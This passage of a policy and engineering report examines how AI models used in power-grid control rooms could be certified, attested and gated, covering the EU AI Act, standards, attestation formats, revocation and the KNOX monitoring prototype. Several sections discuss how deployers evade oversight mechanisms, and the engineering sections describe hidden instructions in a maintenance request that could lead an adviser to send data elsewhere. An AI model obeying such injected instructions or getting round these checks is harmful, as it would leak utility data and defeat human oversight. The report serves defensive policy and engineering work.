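The conformity assessment covers an AI system with an intended purpose, not a model, much as Saparning recommends. This matters most for a utility that builds its own tool. If the utility turns a general-purpose assistant into a safety component, Article 25 makes it the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The company that supplied the assistant must then share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the terms of use could leave the utility responsible for assessing a system built on an assistant it cannot inspect.

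Supplier agreements may also be hard to get for open-weight models. Osborne Clarke's text requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will need. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Read literally, the text requires a utility that downloads an open-weight model to have an agreement with the model's developer, which may have no European office and no reason to sign.

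### Harmonised standards

The EU leaves standards bodies to decide much of what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means in practice. The European Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI drafts it. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity. The authorities must then treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A maker of facial recognition that follows the standards may also assess its own system. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure may do this without following the standards, so they have less reason to adopt them.

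The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. The Commission announced the listing five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard is for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 17 of the Act, which sets out the corresponding duty, requires clear lines of responsibility and written procedures on matters such as design, testing, data, modifications and incident reports.

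CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as a practical way to demonstrate conformity and gives critical infrastructure as an example of high-risk use. But a standard written for every sector cannot contain the tests that an AI model should pass before it advises grid operators.

Its legal effect is also slightly unclear. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's standardisation request likewise ties it to Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The July amendment left Article 40(1) unchanged but added a sentence that refers to a presumption for both sections, so legislators apparently assumed one existed.

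The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and EN 18286 covers one. As of October 2026, the areas still without a standard included risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which have far more to do with how a system behaves than the one EN 18286 covers. iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) show that the texts on cybersecurity and logging were still drafts in July.

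Late standards and slow preparations by national authorities were among the official reasons for postponing the Act. The amendment does not explain why the standards were late, but part of the reason is probably that Europe could not simply adopt existing work. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit, but it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, did not match the quality management that the Act requires, so the joint committee had to write a new text. This was likely to take time, because the committee's experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through national standards bodies, and the Commission reviews the finished text before listing it.

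If the remaining standards do not arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption. For now, much of what the Act will mean in practice depends on committees whose work is hard for outsiders to follow. For example, anyone who wants to read the whole draft standard on cybersecurity has to buy it. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure more openness in this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

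### Certifying a process or a model's behaviour

A certificate can cover how an organisation works or what its product does. The international standards most relevant to a certified-model rule differ in which of these they cover.

| Standard | Who or what must meet it | What meeting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | The organisation has policies, risk assessments and controls for its AI work |
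| ISO/IEC 42006 | A body that audits organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | The body has competent auditors and gives them enough time |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | A body that certifies products, processes or services | The body is impartial and competent, and follows a consistent procedure |
| IEC 61508 | An electronic or programmable system that performs a safety function | The safety function reaches a stated level of reliability |

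Like EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a process. An auditor would check whether the developer assesses risks and keeps its controls working, but the standard sets no minimum performance for any model. ISO/IEC 17065 would suit a body that certified models or complete systems, because those are products. It sets rules for the certifier, but the requirements for the product must come from another document, which nobody has yet written for a control-room adviser.

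IEC 61508 comes closest to certifying behaviour. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, level 2 requires an average probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100 each time the function has to act. Level 3 requires less than 1 in 1,000. A certifier could in principle test an AI system against figures like these. If the system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the certifier can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below $p$ when

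$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

That means about 300 tests without a failure for level 2 and 3,000 for level 3, which is feasible for software that responds in seconds. Choosing the tests is the hard part, because they have to resemble the situations the system will face, and the storms and attacks that matter most are rare and unlike one another. Process certificates avoid this problem because they don't certify a particular model.

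Even IEC 61508 relies on the development process for software. It uses failure probabilities for hardware, whose parts wear out at random. Software faults come from design mistakes, so the standard prescribes development techniques, with stricter requirements at each higher safety integrity level. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, describes a way round this, in which a conventional safety function guards equipment that an AI system controls. A utility could have a certifier examine the safety function against IEC 61508 and examine the AI less strictly, because the safety function would block the most dangerous actions. This looks more practical than certifying the language model itself to IEC 61508, but it protects only against dangers that engineers can define in advance.

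The EU's procedure combines the two approaches, since the provider's documentation must cover its procedures and include signed test reports for the particular system. The test reports are more useful to a gatekeeper, but the only standard listed so far concerns the procedures.

### Audits in the United States

American rules also focus on the developer. Illinois has gone furthest. A law signed there in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. A good audit report could serve as a developer's certificate, which a utility or cloud company might check before signing a contract. But a firm selling a specialised grid product would probably be too small to need an audit.

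The federal counterpart is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have a common standard.

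The phrase "internal controls" suggests that these audits, too, would examine process. For the results to work as certificates, the standards would need a clear pass mark, and somebody would have to supervise the auditors, as accreditation bodies do under ISO/IEC 42006. The auditors would also have to publish which companies or model versions had passed. Since the commitments are voluntary, a company could withdraw from the audits without losing access to anything, unless a law or a customer's contract made access depend on the audits.

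### Recognition across borders

Developers would like one certificate that every country accepts. Governments can move towards this by trusting each other's assessors, so that an American laboratory could test a system against EU requirements. They can go further and accept each other's requirements as equivalent. Article 39 of the EU Act provides for the first arrangement. Assessors from a country that has an agreement with the EU may act as notified bodies if they meet the conditions for European ones or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

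This arrangement currently has nothing to apply to in infrastructure. Under the EU Act, a foreign supplier assesses itself at home and appoints a representative in the EU, who verifies that the supplier has drawn up the declaration and documentation and followed the right procedure. An American utility that accepted the EU declaration would be relying on the supplier's own assessment. An Illinois audit would be of little use to a European utility, because it examines a developer, while the EU Act concerns a system in a stated use.

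To recognize each other's certificates, governments would therefore first have to agree on what a certificate covers. They would then need similar requirements, including a roughly shared view of what failure rate is acceptable, and confidence in each other's supervision of certifiers. They would also have to settle how much of a company's confidential data and model a foreign certifier may see. Finally, they would have to act quickly on each other's revocations, or a model that lost its certificate in France could still be accepted in the United States.

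International standards can help most with supervising certifiers, because ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 42006 let different countries assess certifiers' competence by the same criteria. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably be the easiest to recognise abroad, but it shows the least about any model, and the European Commission has found that the standard does not match the Act. Governments would also refuse some foreign certificates for reasons unrelated to test quality. The Act leaves national security to the member states, and a government that distrusts a supplier's home country is unlikely to trust a certifier there.

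### When an update should void a certificate

A certificate describes a system as it was when it was assessed, but suppliers change their systems often. The EU Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan for and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If someone other than the original provider makes the change, they become the provider.

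Suppose the control-room adviser counts as high-risk and its supplier retrains it every quarter on new outage records. If the original documentation described these updates and their tests, the assessment remains valid. The system needs a new assessment, however, if the utility changes its purpose by letting it operate circuit breakers when the supplier had assessed it only for giving advice.

It is harder to decide whether a certificate still applies after the utility fine-tunes the model. If the supplier did not plan for the fine-tuning, the answer depends on whether it affected compliance, and finding out may mean repeating much of the assessment. The same question arises when a developer replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and if the model is closed, the utility may not know about the change.

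Under internal control, the provider answers these questions alone, and it saves money by concluding that nothing important has changed. The notified-body procedure in Osborne Clarke's text is better designed because the provider must report any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

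Checking model hashes would produce different results from applying the legal test. A gatekeeper that checked only hashes would reject the planned quarterly update but accept the adviser that had gained control of circuit breakers.

A certified-model rule would need to combine hashes with the legal test. The certificate could list permitted actions and cover only listed hashes, written in whatever machine-readable format gatekeepers use. If a planned update passed tests agreed in advance, the certifier would quickly issue a supplement with the new hash. A different underlying model, unplanned fine-tuning or new powers over equipment would require a full assessment. The certifier would have to issue supplements for security repairs very quickly. Otherwise, a utility would have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version it may not use.

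The EU's transitional rule already creates a similar problem, because a supplier with an exempt product can avoid assessment by keeping the old design, even if a newer one would be safer.

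## Technical specifications: how a gatekeeper recognises a certified model

If a certificate lists approved hashes and permitted actions, software can check it each time it receives a model's access request. Suppose the utility runs its control-room adviser on its own server, and the adviser needs live data from the grid's control system. The control system, as gatekeeper, has to establish that a recognised certifier approved this model for this use, that the server is running that model, and that the certificate is still valid. Existing specifications cover most of these checks, but no single specification covers them all.

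### One check from start to finish

The certifier begins by hashing the files it has examined. A suitable format is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A large model consists of many files, including its weights and configuration. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list once. The signature is a separate file, so the certifier doesn't have to repackage the model.

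The format is mainly meant to prove who published a model, so the gatekeeper still has to know that the signing key belongs to a recognised certifier. Permitted uses and an expiry date could go in the format's section for custom annotations, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed support for that section as still to come. Until the section is supported, the certifier could sign a short second document containing the hash of the list, the permitted uses and the expiry date.

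The certificate should also cover the software around the model. SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for listing a system's components, and both have AI profiles for describing models as well as ordinary software. In *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) recommend that such a list name the runtime environment, the versions of the AI framework, critical dependencies and the model's file format. The certifier can hash the list and include the hash in the certificate.

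Next, the certifier enters the certificate in a public log. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe logs that accept new entries but never delete old ones. The log's operator returns a signed receipt proving that the log contains the certificate, and a gatekeeper can check this receipt offline. A dishonest certifier can still approve a bad model, but the approval stays in the log for anyone to see.

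When the adviser requests access, its server has to prove what it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) allows a chain of measurements. Permanent code in the machine hashes the program that loads the operating system, and that program hashes the core of the operating system before starting it. The chain can continue until a trusted program hashes the model's files. The layer beneath the model server has to report the model's hash, because a compromised model server could report a false one.

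The server puts these measurements in an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed list of "claims" about a machine and its software. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (RFC 9711; Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines the format. The standard claims include the software version and whether debugging tools are switched off, but none is specific to AI. Messous and colleagues propose adding AI-specific claims, including one for the model hash, but this is an individual proposal, not an agreed standard.

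A verifier then examines the token. It has already sent the server a random number to include in the signed token, which prevents the server from reusing an old report. The verifier checks that number, traces the signature to a chip maker it trusts, and compares the hashes with those in the certificate. It also checks the permitted uses, the expiry date and a list of revoked certificates. If everything matches, it signs a result for the control system. Lundblade and colleagues include a claim well suited to this step, which links to a certification document held by a registrar. A verifier may issue the claim only if the system has received that certification.

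The result can reach the control system in two ways. In the "passport" model, the server collects the result from the verifier and can show it to several gatekeepers. In the "background-check" model, the control system itself sends the server's evidence to the verifier. A passport saves work and can still be used during a brief verifier outage, but it may be out of date. A background check is probably better before a model is given control of equipment.

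Finally, the control system grants access for a limited time. OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access to online services, could handle this step. A draft posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which writes many internet standards, would put an AI agent's attested identity in an OAuth access token.

The time limit affects how quickly revocation works. If the verifier updates its revocation list every $r$ minutes and access lasts $a$ minutes, a revoked model can keep its access for up to

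$$r + a$$

minutes after the certifier publishes the revocation. With updates every 15 minutes and access lasting an hour, the longest delay is 75 minutes. Shorter intervals reduce the delay but make the control room more dependent on a verifier that is always available.

### Missing standards

The certifier and the gatekeeper need a shared vocabulary for permitted uses. One certifier might write "outage planning" and another "grid advice, read-only", and software could not determine whether either phrase covers rescheduling tonight's maintenance. EAT has an "intended use" claim, but it describes the purpose of the token, not what a model may do. Messous and colleagues propose one claim for a model's capabilities and another for the network addresses it may contact. Software can compare the addresses exactly, but the capabilities are free text. Another draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions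 for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, also covered capabilities and policy constraints but has expired.

RFC 9711 recommends that software ignore claims it does not recognise. A control system that did not understand an "advice only" claim might therefore skip the restriction and grant the model full control. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual proposal, instead requires software to reject any token that contains an unknown claim. This is safer, but adding a claim then requires a new version of the format.

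A certified-model rule could instead rely on an EAT profile, a document that fixes the options and claims for a particular use. The profile could make the permitted-use claim compulsory. Profiles are easy to write and need no registration, so the harder task would probably be persuading everyone to adopt the same one.

Evaluation results have no common format either. The nearest EAT claim records whether a software measurement matched its expected value, which has little to do with how a model behaves. The AI profiles of SPDX and CycloneDX can include performance figures, but two suppliers can report results from different tests. A useful record would identify the test set, the exact configuration, and the number of trials and failures.

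Maruseac and colleagues report that the model-signing group is working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, to add information such as compliance attributes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) has the related aim of making records of model metadata tamper-proof. Signatures would protect a test result from alteration but would not make results from different tests comparable.

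A gatekeeper also needs to know where to look up certificates. The log's receipt proves that the certifier issued a certificate, but not that the certificate hasn't since been revoked. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues leave open how participants learn of changes. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the common software interface for these logs, was still a draft in May 2026. If three countries ran separate logs, a utility might find the certificate in one and miss the revocation in another. A common registry would solve this if certifiers used the same identifier for the same model and someone maintained a list of accepted certifiers.

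Chips from different makers also produce different evidence. Lundblade and colleagues consider it impossible to standardise what machines measure, and how, across all platforms. Tsyrulnikov defines measurements for only two platforms, Amazon's Nitro and Intel's TDX. The format stores both sets under the same labels, although the values mean different things. The draft *An EAT Profile for Device Attestation* (2025) proposes a common format for evidence from devices such as graphics processors, which do most of the computing for large models.

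In the meantime, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the verifier can read each maker's evidence and issue its results in one neutral format, so the control system needs to handle only that format. But the verifier's operator would have to keep up with every new chip and judge whether the protections on different chips are equally strong.

### Thirty-six versions of one model

Suppose a developer offers a base model and two fine-tuned versions, one for grid operators and one for water companies. Each comes in three numerical formats, which store every weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits. The smaller formats save memory but round the numbers more coarsely, which can change some answers. Customers can run the models on four serving systems, the software that loads a model and handles requests. That makes

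$$3 \text{ models} \times 3 \text{ formats} \times 4 \text{ serving systems} = 36 \text{ configurations}$$

If all four serving systems load the same files, the 36 have only nine distinct weight hashes. If each system needs its own file layout, there may be 36 hashes, many of them for identical weights. Tsyrulnikov allows three methods of hashing, which apply to a single file, several files joined in order of their names, or a list of separate file hashes. A certifier and a verifier that chose different methods could get different hashes for the same model. A common package format would help, and ModelPack is a vendor-neutral attempt at one from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025).

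The certificate has to cover more than the weights, because the weights alone do not determine the model's answers. Camargo (2026) explains in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that the same weights can behave differently with different hidden instructions, retrieved documents or sampling settings, which control how the system picks each word. Camargo suggests attesting to hashes of the model, the serving code and these settings together. Five versions of the hidden instructions would increase the number of configurations from 36 to 180.

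Certifying each configuration gives the gatekeeper the clearest answer, because the certifier has tested exactly what the server is running, but it also takes the most work. If each of four serving systems has one update a month, and each update affects nine configurations, the certifier must do $4 \times 9 \times 12 = 432$ new assessments a year, even if no model changes.

A certificate for the whole family would cover the base model and everything derived from it. The certifier could test the base model fully and sample the rest, but if one of the 36 configurations is faulty, testing six at random has an 83% chance of missing it. Sampling makes most sense for formats and serving systems, which are supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so the certifier can give two versions the same inputs and compare their answers. Fine-tuning is supposed to change behaviour, so each fine-tuned model needs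 its own assessment. A family certificate would also have to list every member's hash, because hashes do not show whether two models are related.

The certifier could also certify the update process. It would approve in advance the kinds of change the developer may make and the tests each new version must pass. The developer would run the tests and sign a certificate for the new hash with a key the certifier had authorised for this purpose. The test machine could attest to the software it used, and a public log could record the result. This would be fast enough for monthly updates and urgent repairs. However, the developer would be assessing its own models and might fit them to the tests over time, so the certifier should keep some tests secret and run them itself.

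A combination looks most practical. The certifier would fully assess one configuration of each of the three models and use quicker comparisons for the other 33 configurations. Routine updates would go through an approved process, and only a substantial modification would require a new full assessment.

### Models behind a remote interface

A utility that uses a closed model has no files to hash. Messous and colleagues suggest that the attestation should instead include a model identifier, which the verifier matches against a signed endorsement from the provider. This relies heavily on trust in the provider, which can change the model's files without changing the identifier.

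The utility cannot identify the model by testing its answers either. Camargo gives a short proof. A language model assigns each possible next word $w$ a score $z(w)$, and the scores determine the word's probability, $P(w)$. Suppose a provider wants the service to produce different probabilities, $Q(w)$. It can do so by changing each score to

$$z'(w) = z(w) + \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

as long as the original model gives some probability to every word that $Q$ allows. One model with a hidden adjustment can therefore give exactly the same answers as a different model without one. The answers may reveal that the service has changed, but they cannot show which part of it changed.

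The provider can offer better evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment and signing a receipt for each answer. In Tsyrulnikov's proposal, the receipt contains hashes of the model, the question, the answer and the machine's attestation document. The utility hashes its own copies of the question and answer to confirm that the receipt matches them. It then compares the model hash with the certificate, without seeing the weights. Tsyrulnikov reports successful end-to-end tests on three cloud platforms in February 2026, including one with Nvidia's H100 chip.

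A signed receipt proves that the answer came from a protected machine only if the utility also verifies the attestation document and confirms that the key that signed the receipt belongs to the machine described in that document. Otherwise, a provider could run an uncertified model on an ordinary server and present genuine evidence from another machine. Each receipt also covers only one request. If the adviser calls the model 20 times while planning an outage, the utility gets 20 receipts, and the format provides no way to combine them into proof of the whole task.

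### Why a genuine model can still be unsafe

A model can pass every check and still give dangerous advice. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that a matching hash proves the weights are identical byte for byte but does not rule out harmful answers. The certifier may have missed a fault, or the grid may enter a state that nobody tested. An attacker might also hide instructions in a maintenance request, and the adviser could follow them without any change to its weights. Hashing the adviser's standing instructions would not catch this, because maintenance requests are supposed to vary.

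The check is still necessary, because without it the certifier's test results might be for a different model from the one in use. But the utility also needs a conventional safety function, of the kind ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes, to block dangerous commands from any model.

Attackers who find a flaw in a protected processor may also be able to forge its attestation reports. Tsyrulnikov's format has no way to revoke trust in a compromised platform. A certified-model rule would have to let certifiers or verifiers revoke trust in chips and keys as well as models.

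### Revocation and continuity of service

Suppose the certifier revokes the adviser's certificate during a storm, while operators are using the adviser to reschedule repairs. Stopping the model immediately removes the risk it poses but takes away a tool the operators rely on. A grace period gives them time to switch but leaves a model with a known problem running.

Let $h$ be the expected harm per hour from leaving the model on, $c$ the hourly cost of working without it, $K$ the one-off cost of losing it without warning, and $G$ the number of hours until a replacement is ready. A grace period that lasts until then costs $hG$, while an immediate stop costs $K + cG$. Stopping at once is better when

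$$h > c + \frac{K}{G}$$

For illustration, let $h$ be 3,000 euros, $c$ 1,000 euros and $K$ 20,000 euros. The two options then cost the same if the replacement takes ten hours. If it takes four hours, the grace period costs 12,000 euros and the immediate stop 24,000. If it takes two days, the grace period costs 144,000 euros and the immediate stop 68,000. Unless a sudden stop would do very serious damage, a utility with no replacement ready would often have the weakest case for a grace period, even though it would want the longest one.

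The reason for the revocation largely determines $h$. If an attacker has altered the model or stolen the key that signed its certificate, the gatekeeper should usually stop the model at once. If the certifier has lost its accreditation over paperwork, the model could probably run for weeks while another certifier examined it. Revocation notices should therefore include a reason and a deadline that software can read.

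The control system can also reduce the model's access without ending it, which Birkholz and colleagues mention as a response to failed attestation. It could block the adviser's commands but let it keep reading data and making suggestions. When human reviewers already make the decisions, even stopping the model completely may do little more than add to their work. A model that adjusts voltage automatically is harder to remove, so the utility would need a conventional controller ready to take over.

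If the control system cannot reach the verifier, Birkholz and colleagues count this as a failed check, and by default the gatekeeper does not treat an unchecked system as compliant. A storm that cut the utility's connection could then shut off a properly certified adviser when operators needed it most. An attacker could do the same by overloading the verifier. But if access continued whenever the verifier was unreachable, an attacker could keep a revoked model running by blocking the connection.

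The utility can limit both risks by running a verifier on site with a regularly updated copy of the revocation list. If updates stop, the verifier could keep using its last copy for a fixed period, such as one day. The utility would then have a day to restore the connection, and an attacker who blocked the updates could use a revoked model for at most one extra day, plus any time left on the model's last grant of access.

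## Engineering studies: how well the checks work

An on-site verifier can be no more reliable than the evidence it receives. Engineers have built and measured a few of the checks a certified-model rule would need, but many others exist only as designs.

### Which checks are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI by how close they were to practical use. Five months later, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated another 20 that apply during inference, when a trained model answers requests. Both reviews use a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

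The September ratings rely largely on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second rater independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For these seven mechanisms, kappa is 0.74 if a one-step difference counts as a minor disagreement and 0.53 if every disagreement counts equally. With so few mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

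The September review also uses a weaker definition of "currently deployable". In April the term meant that a working prototype or production system existed, but in September it meant only that a major provider already used the underlying technology commercially, whether or not a regulator could rely on it. The ratings most relevant to a certified-model rule are as follows.

| Check | Hardware review, April | Inference review, September |
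|---|---|---|
| Provider access control | Currently deployable | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion | Near-term, for a different technique |
| Attestation from a trusted execution environment | Requires R&D for regulatory use on AI chips | Near-term |
| Signed certificate for each output | Not rated | Requires R&D |
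| On-chip metering of computation | Requires R&D | Not rated |
| Licensing enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | Not rated |

Access control is the most mature check. Cloud companies already suspend accounts and limit what each customer can use. These controls work well for enforcing a certified-model rule when the provider serves the model itself, but less well when a customer loads its own model onto rented machines, because the provider usually cannot identify that model.

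Attestation could fill that gap. In April Ansari found that the protected AI chips then available could not yet attest to a job spread over several chips, while training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of them. Attestation looks easier when a model is answering requests. Cloud companies already sell protected machines, but none of the four companies offered attestation through the ordinary interface that customers use to query a model. By September Ansari regarded that missing step as a product decision. Ansari uses "near-term" to mean roughly two to three years.

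Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust the hardware. The provider would compute a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the utility could check the proof without seeing the model's weights. Researchers have demonstrated this for small models, but for the largest ones the proofs still take orders of magnitude too much computation for commercial use.

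Metering and licensing inside the chip are further from being ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them a weak defence against a hostile owner. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that estimate, if development began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari advises governments to fund this research before they pass laws that depend on it.

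### Ready against whom

By Ansari's count, 15 of the 20 inference-stage mechanisms have a commercial basis. Providers already identify customers, meter each request, limit the rate of use and cut off accounts. They built these tools for billing and preventing abuse, so the tools may not do what a regulator would want. All four companies filter harmful outputs, for example, but Amazon sells a configurable filter, OpenAI offers a separate classifier that customers call themselves, Google lets customers set thresholds for several categories of harm, and Anthropic filters on its own servers. A certificate that required "output filtering" would therefore mean something different at each company.

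Ansari also rated every mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, its deployer (whoever runs it for users), the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. The results for deployers matter most here, because a utility or cloud company trying to avoid certification would be a deployer. Nine of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a deployer with low capability, two against one with medium capability, and none against a highly capable, state-level one. Three are partly effective against a state-level deployer (attested inference, cryptographic signatures on a model's tool calls, and limits on usage), and the other 17 are inadequate.

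The main reason is that most of the mechanisms operate on a provider's platform, and a state can run models on its own machines. Signatures and attestations work better against states because they are hard to forge, but a state might compromise the keys or the attestation service.

A certified-model rule for infrastructure would mostly be enforced against companies, which are much weaker opponents than states. But even without a state's resources, a company can leave the platform by running an open-weight model on its own server. Ansari excludes such local use from the ratings and notes that mechanisms that depend on a platform lose their effect there.

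Checking a model's identity has a clear advantage over filtering its answers when someone has fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning can remove the safety behaviour that the developer trained into the model, though a separate filter on the provider's servers may still work. An attestation would reveal the change even if the model's answers looked normal, because its hash would no longer match the certified version's.

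Attestation needs an independent verifier. Ansari thinks it can't work under pure industry self-regulation, where the companies being checked also set the standards, and that it is most useful when several countries recognise the same verification authority. A certified-model rule would create at least a national verification authority.

Nor does the hardware have to be unbreakable. For companies, Ansari argues, it only has to make cheating cost more than compliance. Let $c$ be the cost of defeating the hardware. The condition for deterrence then becomes

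$$s < c + p\,(F + L)$$

where, as before, $s$ is the saving from evasion, $p$ the chance of detection, $F$ the fine and $L$ the value of lost access. In the earlier example, an operator saved 400,000 euros by evasion and risked only a 15 million euro fine. If defeating the hardware costs 300,000 euros, the detection rate needed to deter that operator falls from about 2.7% to 0.7%.

### Recognising a job from outside

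A provider that cannot see a customer's model might try to infer what the customer is doing from power use, network traffic and chip load. Ansari reports that, in cooperative settings, classifiers using such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work, and their accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. The September review instead uses "workload classification" to mean logging which parts of a model respond to each request, and no provider in that review gives customers those logs.

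A certified-model rule requires telling certified models from uncertified ones. This is harder than recognising AI training, because both kinds of model can use the same chips in much the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider had a check with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so that it flagged 95% of uncertified jobs and cleared 95% of certified ones. The published 95% figure measures how well classifiers recognised AI training, so it is not evidence that anyone has such a check.

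Now suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are uncertified. The check would correctly flag 95 of them, but it would also wrongly flag 5% of the 9,900 certified jobs, which is 495. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%$$

About five in six flagged jobs would have a valid certificate. Specificity would have to rise to about 99% for even half the flags to be correct.

A provider that automatically stopped every flagged job would therefore mostly stop jobs from customers who had obeyed the rule, and some of those jobs might be helping to run a power grid. Asking flagged customers for an attestation would work better. The provider would then have to examine 590 jobs closely instead of 10,000, and the check would miss only five uncertified ones. This would work only while customers weren't trying to make their jobs look certified.

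### A prototype that checks every action

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a working system that attests to both the model and what it does with its tools. The system is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments in which the EU AI Act lets companies test AI systems before selling them. Its attestations could also help a gatekeeper confirm that a certified adviser had stayed within its permitted actions.

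Suppose a shift supervisor asks the adviser to read tonight's maintenance requests and email a summary. KNOX would handle the request in four steps:

1. A planning model lists the tool calls it expects, in order, along with the operating-system functions that those tools need and any laws that apply.
2. A second model, the executor, carries out the task. A monitor compares each tool call with the list before allowing it.
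3. If a maintenance request contains hidden instructions to send the data elsewhere, and the executor tries to follow them, the monitor blocks the call.
4. The system records every permitted and blocked action in a chain of hashes, so that removing, changing or reordering an entry changes the final hash. A single hardware attestation covers the whole record and ties it to the hashes of the models' weights.

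Each of Tsyrulnikov's receipts covers only one request to a model. KNOX addresses this weakness by allowing a regulator to check the whole task offline, without seeing the weights. Several regulators can do so independently.

Duddu and colleagues ran KNOX on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, with hardware protections switched on for both. They used small open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The tests simulated 40 services, such as email and online shopping, with 333 tools that returned placeholder responses. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and none that matched it. Because the monitor checks for an exact match, a perfect score was almost guaranteed once the plan existed.

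Harmful activity inside a tool was harder to stop. In a separate test of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented only 74% of unauthorised requests to the operating system, because it could not detect some requests made from within a tool. Adding restrictions in the operating system raised this to 100%. But the hardware attestation does not directly prove that these restrictions were active, and Duddu and colleagues leave that gap for future work.

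KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether a disclosure of personal data breaks privacy law. The judge's accuracy varied with the model it was supervising:

| Executor model | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The test set contained equal numbers of lawful and unlawful cases, which makes the judge's blocks look more reliable than they would be if unlawful cases were rare. If only 100 of 10,000 disclosures were unlawful, Ministral, at its measured rates, would block all 100 but also wrongly block 990 lawful ones. The base-rate problem therefore applies to KNOX too, wherever a model has to interpret a rule. Exact comparisons avoid it because they don't involve a statistical guess.

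The system added little delay. Running all four types of check together added at most 0.42% to the time the models took to do the work. The hardware attestation took about four milliseconds per task. These figures exclude the slowdown from running models inside protected hardware, which was under 7% in earlier benchmarks, and the one-off time needed to hash the weights. If these results carried over to a grid adviser, delay would not be a serious objection.

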